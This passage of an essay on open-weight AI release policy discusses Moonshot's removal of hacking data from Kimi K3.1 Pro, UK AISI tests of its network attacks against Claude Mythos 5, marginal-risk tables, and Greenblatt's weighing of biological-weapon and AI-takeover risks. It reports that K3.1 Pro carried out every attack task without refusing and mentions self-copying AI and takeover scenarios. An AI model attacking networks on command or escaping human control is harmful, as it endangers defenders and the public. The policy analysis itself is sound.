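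The *Deep Ignorance* filter, by contrast, covered the training data from the beginning. It also targeted a subject that is easier to separate from ordinary knowledge than hacking is. Exploiting a program takes skills that any good programmer needs, such as reading unfamiliar code, finding bugs and testing ideas, and Moonshot kept training the model on those skills. Moonshot's result is therefore good evidence that removing data late in training does little to weaken hacking in a strong coding model, but poor evidence about a pretraining filter for virology.

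A fair test of filtering for hacking would compare two models of this size, one of them pretrained without security material. That would be very expensive, and the filter might have to remove a lot of useful programming text.

### Tests since the weights came out

Moonshot published the weights on November 4. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the one used to test K3. Mythos 5, from June 2026, was among the best hosted models of that month, and K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to match it.

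*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) compares the two models' attacks on three networks. On the first, where the attacker starts inside, K3.1 Pro completed all 23 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. On a harder version, where the attacker starts outside with no password, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in 10 attempts, at a cost of about $42, and Mythos 5 never did. Neither model got through the third network, which had no planted weakness, in 12 attempts each. With so few attempts, these results can't rule out a modest difference between the two models.

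K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the tasks. AISI ran it as Moonshot served it, without a jailbreak or any change to the weights, whereas it had switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5. So Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data but still published a model that attacks a network when told to. Refusals would have been easy to strip out, but they might have stopped some casual users.

These tests don't show whether Moonshot's removal worked. AISI did not test exploit development, the skill that Moonshot measured, and had no version of K3.1 Pro trained without the removal for comparison. Nobody appears to have published a test of how much fine-tuning would restore the missing skill. Since the removal withheld so little, an attacker may not bother to restore it. But the weights are public, so the test is possible, and it would be useful, especially if Moonshot also shared the unfiltered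 version with trusted testers.

### How much one filtered release can prevent

Many people who worry about open models agree that a developer should ask what its release adds to the models already available. They disagree about which models to compare it with and what to conclude if it adds little.

Moonshot's scores show how a filter's value depends on what the release is compared with. If, as a simplification, attackers always use the highest-scoring open-weight model, a release adds risk only if it scores higher than the best one already available.

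| Best open-weight model already available | Points added by an unfiltered K3.1 Pro | Points added by the filtered K3.1 Pro | Points the filter prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (33.3%) | 57.2 | 47.7 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (85.7%) | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| A model that scores 90.5% or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If K3 were attackers' best alternative, Moonshot's removal would prevent the full 9.5 points. Because they can switch to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, it prevents only half as much, which is one task on the 21-task test. Once someone publishes an unfiltered model as good as the unfiltered K3.1 Pro, the removal prevents nothing.

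A filter therefore matters most on a model that would otherwise be the strongest open-weight model, and only until an unfiltered rival catches up. Kimi K3.1 Pro seemed likely to be such a model. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected it to become the strongest open-weight model overall when its weights were released. But the model that leads on general tests may not lead at hacking, and rankings differ even between hacking tests. In CAISI's tests, the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss 50.5 to 42.2 on one hacking test and lost 49.5 to 40.0 on another.

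The simplification leaves out some reasons to filter a model that isn't the leader. Attackers don't always know which model is best, and some will use the most popular one or whatever runs on their hardware. An attacker may also want one model good at everything, so a strong general model can add risk even if a rival scores slightly higher on exploits.

Each developer can truthfully claim that its own filter would achieve little because another lab has an unfiltered model, and if they all reason this way, nobody filters. Wallace and colleagues defended the release of gpt-oss partly by comparing it with other open models, but they also warn that small additions to risk can accumulate. They want developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as how it compares with other models. A shared rule about filtering would serve that aim better than leaving the decision to each lab.

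### Moonshot's rule and the reply to it

According to Maier's summary, Moonshot explained its decision with the principle that its open releases shouldn't extend the limit of what any AI can do in hacking. It states that K3.1 Pro remains behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that defenders need open models, for instance to check old code that rarely gets a security review, and that these abilities should spread gradually.

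AISI's results broadly support the claim about timing, at least for network attacks, since K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. The case for defenders is also reasonable, because a company that can't send its code to an outside service can run a downloaded model on its own machines. But hackers can use the same model, and they need to find only one flaw that the defenders have missed or haven't yet fixed.

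Maier takes the argument seriously but replies that 81% is a high score for a model anyone can download. He also points out that the key comparison comes from Moonshot's private test, which outsiders can't check. He still values that Moonshot published results with and without the removal, and suggests other developers could report the same comparison.

Moonshot's use of hosted models as the baseline is also a problem, because they have safeguards that a downloaded model lacks. K3.1 Pro can therefore add risk even if hosted models can already do everything it can. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by comparing gpt-oss with open models as well as with o3. But even with open models as the baseline, Moonshot could argue that V4.1-Flash had already added much of the risk.

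### How far open models trail hosted ones

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best hosted ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI measures the gap by finding an earlier hosted model that performs about as well as the open one and counting the months between their releases.

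The estimate depends on the kind of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched hosted models released four months earlier. On long attacks against simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the second result because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also thinks it may slightly underestimate the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. The result for K3.1 Pro in December falls within the same range.

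Open models can become more dangerous even if they stay the same distance behind hosted ones. Hosted models made unusually large advances in hacking in spring 2026, and open models caught up about as quickly as they had after smaller advances. Faisal reports that AISI expects open models to match the abilities of today's best hosted models during 2027. By then, open models may be able to break into the well-secured network that stopped K3.1 Pro, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models already can.

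The gap gives defenders time to use the best hosted models to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good models without safeguards. Filtering could lengthen the gap, but only if it works on hacking and the other leading open developers do it too. By Moonshot's figures, one developer's late removal might add a couple of weeks. These estimates cover only hacking, so they shouldn't be used to predict when open models will reach a given level in biology.

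### Greenblatt's weighing of open release

Marginal risk is of little use to a developer judging whether the first open model at a new level of danger would be acceptable. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, addressed that question soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. His *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons.

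He estimates that such models would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only well-protected hosted models had these abilities. Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people by his count, and he thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires a higher probability or worse pandemics. He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

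At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of publishing the weights, instead of hosting the same model, are that large. On those grounds alone, he would consider open release harmful.

But he worries much more that extremely capable AI systems could later take control from humans. He puts the chance of this at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from AI takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open models could lower that risk by letting safety researchers outside the big companies study and modify them, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks this benefit probably outweighs the deaths from biological weapons, though he wouldn't campaign for such releases.

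His conclusion depends heavily on how large he thinks the later danger is. Twenty percent of about 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. To offset 100,000 deaths, open models would have to prevent only one in 16,000 of those. Someone who expects AI to kill 0.1% of humanity, or 8 million people, would need them to prevent one in 80, which is much harder to believe. Greenblatt notes that the benefits would shrink if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their hosted models.

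One reader objected that safety researchers had mostly used small open models and barely used the largest ones. If so, small open models could provide most of the research benefit, and developers could remove virology or even all biology from them without losing many customers. Greenblatt replied that people do use models with 70 billion parameters and that he expected them to move to somewhat larger ones, but he agreed the benefit was uncertain.

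Filtering fits his argument well because the safety research and public awareness he values don't usually require a model to know virology, so a filter could reduce the harm and keep most of the benefit. He thinks that removing virology data, or unlearning it robustly, might cut the risk by a half or two-thirds, and that companies publishing such models should at least filter the data. On his estimate, that would prevent about 50,000 to 67,000 expected deaths a year.

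Greenblatt's guess implies an r of 0.5 to 0.67, which now looks optimistic for attackers who can retrain a model. It is more plausible for the amateurs he has in mind, many of whom would use the model without retraining it. With a harm this large, even an r of 0.1 would prevent 10,000 expected deaths a year, but only if attackers can't download an equivalent unfiltered model.

Greenblatt also thinks open release will probably become harmful once models can make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. O'Brien's account of agents running his experiments around the clock suggests that the first condition is much closer than it was in 2025. A virology filter would not reduce either danger, because both come from general skill at programming and research, which developers of open models have good reason to keep.
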